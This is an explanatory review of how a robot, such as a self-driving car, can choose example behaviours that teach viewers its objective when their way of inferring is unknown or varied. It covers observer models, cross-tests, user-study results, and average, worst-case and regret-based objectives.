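# Choosing examples of robot behavior to teach viewers whose way of inferring is unknown or varied

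## How a robot teaches its objective by example, and why the viewer matters

A robot can teach people its objective by showing them its behavior in a few selected situations. From these examples, people work out what the robot is optimizing and can then predict what it will do in situations they have never watched. This technique in human-robot interaction belongs to machine teaching, the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer should pick examples for a learner. It reverses inverse reinforcement learning, a standard robotics problem in which a machine watches behavior and infers the objective behind it. Here a person does the inferring, so the robot needs some account of how that person will infer the objective.

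The running example is a self-driving car, which *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) also uses. The car has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn, but another car is in the way. It can speed up and cut in front, or brake and merge behind. A passenger will expect it to brake if they know it puts safety far above speed, and may be frightened if they don't. Passengers can learn this priority by watching the car in situations where a bold car and a cautious car would drive differently. Hours on an empty highway would not help, because either kind of car would stay in lane at the speed limit.

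### Rewards, beliefs and the choice of situations

The car chooses how to drive by maximizing a reward function, a rule that scores its behavior. The usual form is a weighted sum of features:

$$R_\theta(\xi) = \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory (the car's path and its speed along it), each $\phi$ measures one feature of that trajectory, and each $\theta$ is the weight on that feature. Huang and colleagues use five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. All five weights are negative, so a bold car differs from a cautious one only in the size of its penalty for closeness relative to the other penalties. The weights and the situation together determine the best trajectory.

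Lee, Admoni and Simmons argue in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot should not simply print its weights, because people find it hard to predict behavior from precise numbers, especially when there are many features. People more naturally infer motives from behavior. In the paper's example, a manager who sees a new worker arrive on time every day concludes that the worker values punctuality and expects the worker to be on time for other work events.

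The standard treatment describes such a viewer with Bayes' rule. The viewer starts with a prior belief $P(\theta)$ over candidate weights and revises it after each example:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

Write $\theta^*$ for the true weights and $\xi_E^*$ for the car's best trajectory in situation $E$. The robot's problem is then to find the situations after which the viewer puts the most probability on the truth:

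$$\max_{E_1,\dots,E_n} \; P(\theta^* \mid \xi_{E_1}^*,\dots,\xi_{E_n}^*)$$

The example set consists of the chosen situations and the robot's best behavior in each. Huang and colleagues search 21,216 simulated highway situations and repeatedly add the one that raises this probability most. They stop at ten, or earlier if no other situation raises it.

The term $P(\xi \mid \theta)$ is how plausible a particular viewer would find the trajectory $\xi$ if the car had weights $\theta$, so it describes the viewer rather than the car. An observer model supplies this term, and different observer models lead to different example sets.

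### Observers that eliminate and observers that discount

In the simplest observer model, the viewer has perfect judgment and rules out any candidate reward for which the trajectory is not exactly the best one. The remaining candidates stay equally likely. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot that loses one point for every action and an unknown number for entering mud. If the robot takes two extra actions to go around mud, entering the mud must lose it at least two points. If it takes ten actions to deliver a package, the delivery must be worth at least ten. Each example divides the space of possible weights along a line, and the viewer discards the weights on the wrong side.

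People are unlikely to be this exact, since they can't reliably tell a perfect trajectory from a nearly perfect one. Huang and colleagues relax the model in two ways, both using a distance $d$ between the trajectory shown and the best trajectory for the candidate reward.

An elimination observer has a tolerance $\tau$. It drops a candidate if $d > \tau$ and otherwise leaves it alone. A soft observer never drops anything; the likelihood of the trajectory falls off smoothly with distance:

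$$P(\xi_E^* \mid \theta) \;\propto\; e^{-\lambda\, d}$$

A large $\lambda$ means a discerning viewer, a small one a viewer whom each example barely moves.

An invented case makes the difference visible. Say the car is bold, and the viewer thinks it equally likely to be bold, moderate or cautious. The car cuts in front of another. A moderate car's best trajectory would have been 1 meter away on average, a cautious car's 6 meters away. The viewer's belief after this one example depends heavily on the observer model:

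| Observer model | Bold (true) | Moderate | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination, $\tau$ = 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Elimination, $\tau$ = 2 m | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Elimination, $\tau$ = 10 m | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Soft, $\lambda$ = 0.5 per meter | 60% | 37% | 3% |

None of the elimination observers learns anything when the example is repeated, but the soft observer's probability for "bold" rises from 60% to 73%. Whether a second, near-identical example is useful therefore depends on who is watching.

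The distance itself can mean several things. Huang and colleagues try three:

- **Lost reward:** how much a car with the candidate weights would lose, by its own scoring, if it drove the trajectory on show instead of its best one.
- **Physical distance:** the average gap between the two trajectories over time.
- **Type of maneuver:** zero if both trajectories follow the same strategy, such as merging in front, and infinite otherwise.

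With the maneuver measure, the values of $\tau$ and $\lambda$ no longer matter, and the elimination and soft observers become the same model. The perfect judge is an elimination observer that measures lost reward with a tolerance of zero.

If $\tau$ is too large, an example from almost any situation rules out few candidates, and if it is too small, one example appears to settle the matter and the robot stops there, as happens with the perfect judge in the driving simulator. Huang and colleagues chose $\tau$ and $\lambda$ on the assumption that people are teachable but inexact. From a range of powers of ten, they took the value that produced the most distinct examples while still appreciably improving the viewer's belief after the first. This is a reasonable guess that was not based on measurements of people, but in their user study, a set built for one of these inexact observers taught people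 better than the single example chosen for the perfect judge.

### What inference style covers

Inference style means the features of a viewer's reasoning that an observer model describes. These include noise ($\tau$ or $\lambda$), the measure of similarity, and prior beliefs. Prior beliefs can change which example is best. *No Learner Left Behind*, by Zhu, Liu and Lopes, gives the case of a student learning an average from data. Suppose the true value is 10, and the student starts from a guess of 4 and gives that guess the same weight as one observation. The ideal single example is then 16, because the average of 4 and 16 is 10. A student who starts at 8 needs 12. A robot that shows only its real best behavior can't make up data like this, but it can pick situations relevant to a particular viewer's initial mistake.

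A viewer's memory also affects which examples teach best. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues had 600 people learn to sort lines into two categories by length, from 20 training lines. For a simulated learner with unlimited recall, lines close to the boundary between the categories do as well as any set can, with an expected error of 22%. For a simulated learner with limited recall, the same lines give an expected error of 40%, while two clumps far from the boundary give about 25%. People behaved like the learner with limited recall. Those who trained on the near-boundary lines did worse than those who trained on random ones, although 97% of participants could tell the two lines nearest the boundary apart. Sorting lines is very different from inferring a car's priorities, but Lee and colleagues have the same worry about robot examples. The sets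 that are most efficient for a perfect reasoner consist of a few subtle borderline cases, which may be the hardest for a person to use.

Viewers also differ in what they notice. Huang and colleagues assume that the viewer knows which features matter. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, drop that assumption. In their example, five cells in a row have rewards that rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the learner perceives only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best behavior is to go right and stay there, but going left and staying there passes through the middle cell just as often, so the learner can't tell the two apart and may go to the wrong end. Moving back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right earns less reward but is a safer demonstration, because at worst the learner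 will move back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its left. Their "teaching risk" measures the size of the part of the true reward weights that lies in directions the learner cannot perceive. When it is zero, a learner who matches the demonstration on every feature it perceives also earns the same true reward as the demonstration. This is a mathematical result about simulated learners, and Haug and colleagues did not test it on people.

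The largest difference in style is that some viewers may not infer a reward at all, and instead copy the action from the most similar example. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built example sets for each kind of reasoning and tested them on 147 people. In an unfamiliar medical task, choosing HIV treatments from disguised test results, 78% of participants described copying and only one described anything like inferring a reward. Participants predicted 45% of actions correctly with sets built for copying, against 33% with sets built for inferring a reward. In a grid navigation task, 27% described inferring a reward, 15% described copying, and the rest were too vague to classify. Accuracy there was about the same with either set (38% against 37%). For simulated learners in the same grid, a set built for the other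 kind of reasoning cut accuracy from 78% or better to 22% or worse. The simulations therefore overstate how much a mismatch hurts people's predictions, at least in the grid, though the medical task shows that it can hurt them.

More recent evidence suggests that viewers infer rewards, but does not settle the matter. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) asked 25 people to explain their predictions in writing as they learned the behavior of two grid-world robots. Fifteen reasoned mostly about features and their costs, and two mostly copied. The other eight mainly restated the task, commented on their own confusion or confidence, or fitted no category. Narayan takes this as support for the usual model, in which observers infer rewards, and the people who did so tended to predict better. But that model may not describe the other ten. Researchers have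 still mostly kept to it, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the typical student model in this line of work.

### One unknown viewer, or many different ones

Sometimes a robot has a single viewer whose way of inferring is unknown. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulate a robot arm that reaches for a plate and has to show a person nearby that it isn't reaching for the cup. Some simulated people learn most from an exaggerated sweep toward the plate, others from a direct reach. When the robot can't tell which kind of person is watching, it does best at first with a slightly exaggerated motion, which both kinds can interpret.

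In the second form, an audience of people with different styles watches the same examples. The robot can use a single viewer's answers to resolve its uncertainty about that viewer, but an audience stays mixed however well the robot knows its members. This difference remains even though a 30% chance that a single viewer copies and an audience in which 30% copy give the same average. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) shows that for some classes no single demonstration teaches everyone, even when the teacher knows every learner's model perfectly.

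The robot can respond in three ways. It can hedge by showing one set of examples that works tolerably for every plausible viewer. It can split an audience into groups and show each group its own set. Or it can try to identify a viewer's style of inference by asking questions, usually prediction tests like the ones Narayan used, in which the person sees a new layout and marks the path they expect the robot to take. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes the general version, in which the teacher knows what kind of learner it has but not the learner's exact settings. The teacher asks for a prediction, updates its estimate of those settings, and goes back to teaching.

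Each response requires more examples, reduces accuracy or takes time for questions. The smallest number of examples that teaches a given target to a given learner is called the teaching dimension. It is a crude measure of effort because, as Zhu, Singla and colleagues point out, some examples are harder for a person to absorb than others. The loss in accuracy is how much worse a viewer does than they would with a set made for them, measured by the probability they put on the true reward or by the predictions they get right. Hedging tends to require more examples or reduce accuracy. Splitting viewers into groups means preparing several sets and knowing who belongs in which group, and identifying a viewer's style takes up their time before it improves anything. A robot that hedges also has to choose whether to judge a set by the average result over viewers, by the result for the worst-served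 viewer, or by regret, which is how far each viewer falls short of what their own best set would have achieved.

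## Listing the plausible viewers and testing an example set on all of them

A robot needs a list of the ways its viewers might reason before it can hedge, split the audience or ask useful questions. This list, called the model family, can hold a few separate observer models, such as one viewer who infers rewards and one who copies, or a range of settings for a single model, such as every noise level between two limits. The robot can then build an example set for each member of the family and check how well that set teaches all the other members. This check, called the cross-test, takes only computing time, but it can't reveal problems with viewers who are missing from the list.

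### Which differences to include

Two viewers who learn best from the same examples can share one observer model, however differently they think. The family of observer models should account for a difference between viewers if it changes which examples are best or how many a viewer needs.

Noise clearly qualifies. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, studied what happens when a teacher is wrong about its learner. Their simulated learner has to tell moths from butterflies and considers 67 candidate rules for doing so. It starts with a prior weight $Q_0(h)$ on each rule $h$. Each labeled image then multiplies the weight of every rule it contradicts by $1-\eta$:

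$$Q(h \mid S) = Q_0(h)\,(1-\eta)^{m_h(S)}$$

Here $m_h(S)$ is the number of images in the set $S$ that contradict rule $h$. The learning rate $\eta$ works much like $\lambda$ in the soft observer. At $\eta = 1$, a single contradiction removes a rule, as with an elimination observer. The teacher looks for the smallest set that brings the learner's expected error down to a target $\epsilon$.

Suppose the teacher knows the learning rate but has the prior wrong, so that each estimated weight lies between $1-\delta_1$ and $1+\delta_2$ times the true one. Devidze and colleagues prove that the learner's error is then at most

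$$\epsilon \cdot \frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}$$

If the estimates are off by up to half in either direction, the error is at most three times the target. No such limit exists for a wrong learning rate. For a mistake of any size, there are tasks in which the learner's error stays at one half or more, and tasks in which the teacher shows far more examples than necessary.

A viewer with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.5$ needs ten examples to cut a wrong candidate's weight to a thousandth of its starting value, if every example contradicts that candidate. A teacher who believes $\eta$ is 0.9 stops after three, when an eighth of the weight remains, and one who believes it is 0.1 shows 66. Devidze and colleagues simulated mistakes over the same range and found that overestimating the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, while underestimating it could make the set very large.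 Most of the damage seemed to come from stopping at the wrong time rather than from picking the wrong examples, so they suggest basing the decision to stop on the learner's actual progress.

The model family should therefore cover noise more finely than prior beliefs, except when viewers may have extreme priors. A passenger who is almost certain that the car is cautious may give "bold" a thirtieth of the weight that the robot assumes, and the guarantee is of little use when the estimate is that far off. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations about sorting images, and although the result probably carries over to people who infer a robot's reward, nobody has shown this.

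Mistakes about features did less harm in the moth simulation, where the teacher was slightly wrong about each image's features. The proof for this case assumes that a small shift in the features rarely changes what a rule predicts. It doesn't cover a viewer who misses a feature completely, like Haug and colleagues' learner who perceives only the middle cell. If some passengers may not notice how close the other car is, the family of observer models needs a separate one for them.

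Copying also needs its own model, because a copier has no beliefs about rewards that could be more or less noisy. Lage and colleagues write such a viewer as a network of situations, in which the link $v(s,s')$ is stronger the more alike two situations are. In situations the viewer has seen, the prediction is whatever the robot did. Elsewhere it is an average over the other situations, weighted by similarity:

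$$\hat\pi(s) = \frac{\sum_{s'} v(s,s')\,\hat\pi(s')}{\sum_{s'} v(s,s')}$$

To build a set for this viewer, the researchers repeatedly add the situation that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the situations not shown. For a viewer who infers rewards, they choose trajectories that together rule out the rewards under which the robot's behavior would not be best.

Adding a copier also changes how the robot has to score a set, because a copier has no beliefs about $\theta$ and so assigns no probability to the true weights $\theta^*$. The robot needs a score that applies to both copiers and viewers who infer $\theta$. The obvious choice is the share of the robot's actions that each viewer predicts correctly.

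### How people differ in practice

The case for including copiers is based on how participants in a study by Lage and colleagues described their own reasoning. Most participants in the medical task described copying, while in the grid task more described inferring a reward. Each participant saw only one task, so the study shows that the usual method depends on the task, but not that individuals switch methods. The researchers had expected less reward inference in the medical task because a drug's effect is harder to foresee than that of a step on a grid. They also suspect that people copy more when a subject is unfamiliar.

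In the grid, the 20 people who described inferring a reward predicted 66% of actions correctly, while the 11 who described copying predicted 27%. Those who inferred rewards did equally well with either example set. Some of the accuracy gap between the groups may reflect ability or effort, since people who understood the task well may also have written clearer descriptions.

Participants also relied on features that neither observer model included. In the grid task, one person decided that the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that it responds only to the color of the tiles. In the medical task, which showed test results as bar charts, some people compared the heights of individual bars and others the overall shape of the chart. The family of observer models was too narrow to include these viewers, so the simulated scores were too optimistic. On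 the questions that people answered, the simulations with a matching set predicted 67% to 78% accuracy in the medical task and 78% to 100% in the grid task. People scored below 50% in both, though still well above the 25% and 20% expected from guessing.

Self-reports like these are the natural source of weights for the family, but they are rough, and most of those from the grid task were too vague to use. The 363 written explanations that Narayan collected were clearer. Two coders agreed on 78% of the explanations they both read, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Narayan then labeled each person by the type of explanation they gave most often, which hides any mixing of methods. The lessons were also designed to contrast the costs of different features, which may have encouraged people to write about features.

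### Setting the range

A family can also be too wide. The viewer with a tolerance of 10 meters watched the car cut in and still thought it equally likely to be bold, moderate or cautious. If no situation produces trajectories more than 10 meters apart, this viewer stays at 33% whatever the robot shows. Including them doesn't change a ranking of sets by average result, because they add the same amount to every set. But if the robot judges each set by its worst-served viewer, every set may score 33%, which would make the comparison useless.

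At the other extreme, a viewer who learns perfectly from every set also can't help the robot choose between sets, and can make a poor set look better than it is.

One way to set the limits is to extend the rule that Huang and colleagues used to choose $\tau$ and $\lambda$. They required the full set of examples to raise the viewer's probability for the true weights by at least 0.1 over the first example alone, then chose the passing setting with the most distinct examples. To cover a range of viewers, the robot could keep every setting that passes. That would exclude viewers who learn almost nothing and those who learn everything from one example. A short pilot with real viewers would be a better guide to where the range should end.

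### Running and reading a cross-test

The robot builds the best example set it can for each observer model in the family. It then runs every observer model on every set and records the scores in a table, with a row for each set and a column for each model. The table should also include a row for a simple alternative, such as randomly chosen examples.

Lage and colleagues published a small table of this kind for the sets they showed to people. The scores are the share of actions that a simulated viewer predicts correctly in situations outside the set:

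| Example set | Medical task: copier | Medical task: infers rewards | Grid: copier | Grid: infers rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for copying | 89% | 44% | 63% | 20% |
| Built for inferring rewards | 76% | 91% | 24% | 91% |

Each column shows how every set does with one viewer. The set built for that viewer should rank first, as it does in all four columns here. If it doesn't, the method for choosing examples has missed a better set.

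Each row shows how one set does when the robot is wrong about the viewer. In the medical task, a copier does 13 points worse with the set built for inferring rewards than with the copier's own set, while a viewer who infers rewards does 47 points worse with the set built for copying. A robot with no idea who is watching should therefore show the set built for inferring rewards. In the grid, either set fails badly with the wrong viewer, so the robot has to find out who is watching or search for a compromise set.

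The table also shows how much the weights matter. In the medical task, the set built for copying has the higher average only if more than about 78% of viewers copy, which happens to be the share of participants who described copying. The choice therefore depends on the remaining fifth, nearly all of whom gave answers too vague to classify. If even a few of them were copying, the set built for copying is better. People did predict more actions correctly with that set.

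The 12-point advantage that people showed may be larger than they would get in ordinary use, because they answered only nine questions, and these separated the two sets much more sharply than the task as a whole. On those nine questions, a simulated copier scores 67% with its own set and 33% with the other, compared with 89% and 76% over the whole task.

A viewer doesn't always do worse with examples chosen for another kind of viewer. Lage and colleagues also ran their simulations on a small version of the game Pac-Man, where the viewer who infers rewards did about as well with the set built for copying as with its own. In that game, a robot that didn't know which of the two kinds of viewer it had could show the set built for copying.

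### A cross-test of driving examples

Huang and colleagues ran a larger cross-test and then tried the same sets on people, so their study is the best available check on whether the simulated table predicts anything. Each of their highway situations has three lanes and one other car, whose lane, position and speed vary. In most of them the robot car reaches its goal without having to deal with the other car. The rest fall into three classes:

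- **Merging:** the car moves into the right lane either in front of the other car or behind it.
- **Braking:** the car stays behind a car ahead or changes lanes to pass it.
- **Tailgating:** the car changes lanes to escape a car behind it or speeds up to keep a safe distance.

The cross-test had eight sets of examples. Six came from the inexact observer models, each of which pairs either elimination or soft updating with one of the three measures of distance. One came from the perfect judge, and one was random. Seven simulated viewers watched each set, and the score was the probability each viewer assigned to the true weights at the end.

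The perfect judge needs only one example because every wrong set of weights would have produced a slightly different trajectory in the chosen situation. All eight example sets, including the random one, taught this viewer equally well, so the perfect judge's column doesn't help to choose among them. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the perfect judge is a poor model of people, whose learning probably depends on which examples they see.

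The two sets built with physical distance worked best across the other viewers. This may be because trajectories that are far apart on the road usually also differ in the maneuver and in the reward they earn, so every viewer in the family can learn something from examples chosen this way. The random set taught almost nothing to any viewer except the perfect judge.

### What happened with people

For the first user study, Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online. They excluded 30 who couldn't name the car's two possible goals afterward, which left 161. Each participant watched one set of examples, then saw four possible trajectories for each of six new situations. For each situation, they picked the trajectory that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

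Physical distance also worked best with people, and lost reward worked worst. But the effect of the distance measure was only marginal (p = 0.07), so differences at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the measure made no difference. Whether the observer model used elimination or soft updating had no detectable effect.

The best combination was physical distance with elimination. People who saw this set scored significantly higher than those who saw the perfect judge's single example (p = 0.025). That p-value overstates the evidence, because Huang and colleagues picked the winner from five distinct inexact models using the same data. Multiplying it by five, the usual rough correction, gives about 0.12. Most of the other inexact models' sets led to scores little better than the perfect judge's, even though they contained more examples. Across the conditions, the number of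 examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03).

A second group watched eight random situations, to imitate a passenger who rides along. Of the 33 recruits, 28 stayed in the analysis. To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky selection, Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 random sequences and used the middle-ranked one. The set built with physical distance and elimination did somewhat better than this random sequence, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The perfect judge's example appeared to do worse than random.

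The simulations therefore only weakly predicted the top of the human ranking. They were badly wrong about the random set, which was almost worthless to every inexact simulated viewer but competitive with the other sets when shown to people. Every simulated viewer inferred rewards, so a mistake in that shared assumption could not show up in the table.

### Covering every type of maneuver

Huang and colleagues examined people's answers to find the reason. People did well on a maneuver if they had seen an example of it, but if they had seen only the opposite maneuver, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For instance, someone who has only seen the car merge in front tends to expect it to merge in front every time. A viewer who infers rewards wouldn't make this mistake, because the same reward weights can make merging in front best in one situation and merging behind best in another.

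To measure this, they counted the helpful examples each person had seen of each maneuver. The count was $x$ if the person had seen the maneuver $x$ times, and $-y$ if the person had never seen it but had seen its opposite $y$ times. This count correlated strongly with scores (r = 0.83), while the plain number of examples had not. Because they devised the count after seeing the data, the correlation could have come partly from searching for a measure that fit, so they ran a new study to test the idea.

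In the new sets, the robot gets a bonus for each type of maneuver that it shows:

$$\max_{E_1,\dots,E_n} \; P(\theta^* \mid \xi_{E_1}^*,\dots,\xi_{E_n}^*) + \beta \cdot (\text{number of maneuver types shown})$$

The bonus weight $\beta$ is zero until no further example would appreciably raise the probability of the true weights. The robot then adds the most informative example of each missing maneuver. There are two maneuvers in each of the three classes and two in the remaining situations, so this adds at most eight examples.

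Huang and colleagues recruited another 63 people and kept 53. Some saw the physical-distance set with the missing maneuvers added, and others saw one random example of each maneuver. The comparisons with ordinary random examples came out as follows:

| Example set | Compared with random examples |
|---|---|
| Physical distance with elimination | Better, but not significantly (p = 0.23) |
| Random, with every maneuver covered | No significant difference (p = 0.159) |
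| Physical distance with elimination, every maneuver covered | Significantly better (p = 0.049) |

Only the combination did significantly better than random examples, with a p-value of 0.049. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for making several comparisons, and any correction would push that value above 0.05. They also report a marginal overall benefit from coverage (p = 0.07), but the F statistic they give, 1.82, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.

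Coverage is still a sensible precaution because it takes little effort and guards against a mistake that people made. Coverage also suggests viewers to add to the family. Huang and colleagues propose that people may first predict which maneuver the car will choose and then its exact trajectory, or that they may partly copy. A robot could write either idea as an observer model and rerun the cross-test with it.

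### Cross-tests in education, and simulated viewers built from language models

Education researchers face the same problem when they design teaching policies, which are rules for what a student should work on next. Trials with students are expensive, so researchers often simulate a policy first. But if they test it on the same student model they used to design it, the simulation can overestimate how well the policy works. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, propose simulating each policy under several student models instead. They applied this method to software that teaches fractions and to an experiment in which people learned a concept from examples. In these cases, the method could show that a new policy might fail with real students, or that one might succeed.

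For a robot, the matrix works best as a filter before a user study. An example set is worth testing on people if it beats the current set under every observer model, and is a poor candidate if it does so under only one. Even a set that passes this filter may still fail with people. In a later trial, real students showed no significant difference between a simple policy and the standard one, although several student models had predicted that the simple policy would do better. The students differed from those whose data were used to build the models, and the problems came in a different order.

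Language models could stand in for viewers whom nobody knows how to describe with an equation. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) uses a language model to evaluate written explanations of driving. The model receives a traffic scenario and an explanation, then chooses a vehicle's final goal and its next maneuver from four options each. If a set of driving examples replaced the explanation, the results would fill one column of a cross-test. Different prompts might add columns for other viewers, such as a passenger who copies or one who ignores the distance between cars. However, prompting a model to copy doesn't guarantee that its predictions will resemble those of a person who copies.

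Work on tutoring gives reason for caution. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that many recent projects use simulated students both to train and to evaluate tutoring systems, often with only a simple prompt. Researchers have done little to measure how good these simulations are. Scarlatos and colleagues propose measures that compare the language, behavior and thinking of simulated students with those of real ones.

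A robot designer needs to check only whether simulated viewers rank example sets in the same order as people do. Existing user studies provide some results to test against. In the driving task, a realistic group of simulated viewers should learn a fair amount from eight random examples, and should do worse on a maneuver after seeing only the opposite one. In the medical task, they should predict more actions correctly with the set built for copying.

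## Choosing between the average viewer, the worst-served viewer and regret

A cross-test gives the robot a table of scores, but the table determines the choice only if one example set is best for every viewer. The robot can discard any set if another does at least as well for every viewer and better for at least one. That usually leaves several sets, each of which suits some viewers better than others. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes choosing among such options as the fundamentally hard part of deciding under uncertainty. Decision theorists have three prominent rules for this choice, and a robot can use any of them as its objective.

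### The three objectives and what each one needs

Write $V(D,m)$ for the score that a viewer with observer model $m$ reaches after watching the example set $D$. The average objective gives each model a weight $w_m$, with the weights adding up to one, and chooses

$$\max_D \; \sum_m w_m\, V(D,m)$$

Each model's weight is the probability that a single viewer reasons that way, or the share of an audience that does. The robot needs a weight for every model in the family, and these weights are often guesses.

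The worst-case objective needs only the list of models:

$$\max_D \; \min_m \; V(D,m)$$

The regret objective compares each viewer's score with the best score that any available set could give that viewer:

$$\min_D \; \max_m \; \big[V^*(m) - V(D,m)\big], \qquad V^*(m) = \max_{D'} V(D',m)$$

Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret. It needs no weights, but the robot has to find the best set for every model before it can compare sets. All the sets should also have the same length limit, because otherwise every short set would have high regret compared with a long set tailored to one model.

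Minimizing the average regret, rather than the largest, selects the same set of examples as maximizing the average score, because a viewer's best possible score doesn't depend on what the robot shows, as Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. The worst-case and regret objectives also agree when the best achievable result is the same in every state of the world, as Manski notes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). For a robot, this would mean that every viewer could learn equally well from a set made for them. The two objectives can differ when some viewers are harder to teach than others.

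### A table on which all three disagree

Suppose a self-driving car's passenger may be any of three viewers. The exact viewer judges trajectories perfectly. The noisy viewer often can't tell good trajectories from slightly worse ones. The skeptical viewer starts out almost sure of the wrong priorities for the car. The car can show one of three sets of examples, P, Q or R. The scores below are invented, and each is the probability that a viewer assigns to the true reward after seeing a set. The average treats the three viewers as equally likely.

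| Set | Exact | Noisy | Skeptical | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.583 | 0.35 | **0.30** |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | **0.600** | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| R | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.550 | **0.55** | 0.45 |

The best scores for the three viewers are 1.00, 0.70 and 0.55. With P, the exact viewer reaches its best score, the noisy viewer falls short by 0.30 and the skeptical viewer by 0.20, so the largest regret is 0.30. The exact viewer falls short by 0.40 with Q and by 0.45 with R, so both have a larger maximum regret than P. A robot that uses minimax regret therefore shows P, while one that uses the average objective shows Q and one that uses the worst case shows R.

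Here the worst case and minimax regret rank the sets in opposite orders. In an example in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the best of four options under the worst-case rule also comes last under minimax regret. In the passenger table, the skeptical viewer has the lowest score with P and Q, so the worst-case objective depends mostly on that viewer. Minimax regret depends mainly on the exact viewer, who can lose the most from a set made for someone else.

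### The average can abandon a minority

The average objective works best when the weights come from data, such as a pilot study of how passengers reason. The other two objectives don't use that information.

The choice can be very sensitive to the weights, though. If the exact viewer has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, P scores 0.688 on average and Q still scores 0.600, so the robot switches to P. If the other two viewers split the remaining weight evenly, P overtakes Q once the exact viewer's weight passes 0.36, which a designer can't reliably tell from a third. Close to the switching point, a mistake hardly changes the average, but it changes a lot for individual passengers. Moving from Q to P raises the exact viewer from 0.60 to certainty but lowers the noisy viewer from 0.70 to 0.40 and the skeptical viewer from 0.50 to 0.35. With the weights at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, half of the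 passengers would then think that the car probably has other priorities, even though P is still the best choice on average.

### The worst case can hang on one implausible viewer

R guarantees at least 0.55 whoever is watching, and the robot needs no weights to establish this. But the guarantee depends heavily on who is on the list. Without the skeptical viewer, the lowest scores are 0.40 for P, 0.60 for Q and 0.55 for R, so the robot shows Q. If the skeptical viewer is put back and a passenger who is barely watching is added, the passenger ends at 0.12 with P, 0.11 with Q and 0.10 with R. These are the lowest scores for each set, so the robot shows P. Compared with R, this raises the score of a passenger who learns almost nothing from any set by 0.02 and lowers the skeptical viewer's from 0.55 to 0.35.

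Anderson and Zachary study the same problem in planning electricity supply, where a single disaster scenario with high costs under every plan can determine which plan is chosen. They argue that worst-case rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. A robot designer who plans for the worst-served viewer has to justify including each observer model as carefully as a designer who uses an average would justify the weight given to each model.

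Pure worst-case planning also tends to make robots overcautious. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) discusses robots that learn a reward from human demonstrations and remain unsure of it. A robot that plans for the worst possible reward may avoid unfamiliar red flooring because it could be lava. Similarly, a robot that teaches for the worst-served viewer may choose all its examples for a kind of viewer who probably doesn't exist.

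Caution reduces teaching performance less when viewers differ only in noise. In the image-sorting simulations in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014), a teacher that allowed for a moderately noisy learner did about as well as one that knew the exact noise level, and much better than one that assumed no noise. The paper's test on human workers fixed the assumed noise at one value, so it doesn't compare ways of handling the uncertainty.

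### Regret can accept a poor result

Minimax regret works well when one passenger is barely watching. This passenger's regrets are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, too small to affect the choice, so the robot still shows P. More generally, minimax regret counts only the losses that the robot could have avoided by showing different examples, so it ignores differences between viewers that no example set can change.

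Anderson and Zachary offer some evidence that minimax regret does better on average than the worst-case rule. They drew costs at random between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost gave 0.325, the best possible result here. Minimax regret came very close to that without using probabilities.

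The drawback of using regret is that a viewer can have low regret and still learn little. P leaves the skeptical viewer at 0.35, a regret of only 0.20, because no set gets them above 0.55. A viewer who can reach 0.30 at best can never have a regret above 0.30, even if they end up with no belief in the true reward. The viewers who are hardest to teach therefore have the least influence on what the robot shows.

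Minimax regret can also depend on sets that the robot would never use. Suppose a longer search turns up a set S that takes the noisy viewer to 0.90 but leaves the other two at 0.20. The robot would not choose S, because its largest regret is 0.80. But S raises the best result available for the noisy viewer, so P's largest regret rises to 0.50 while Q's stays at 0.40, and the robot switches from P to Q. Economists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary worry that a company could exploit it by submitting a project just to change which of the others wins. For a robot, the risk is that a careless search for one viewer's best set can change what every viewer sees.

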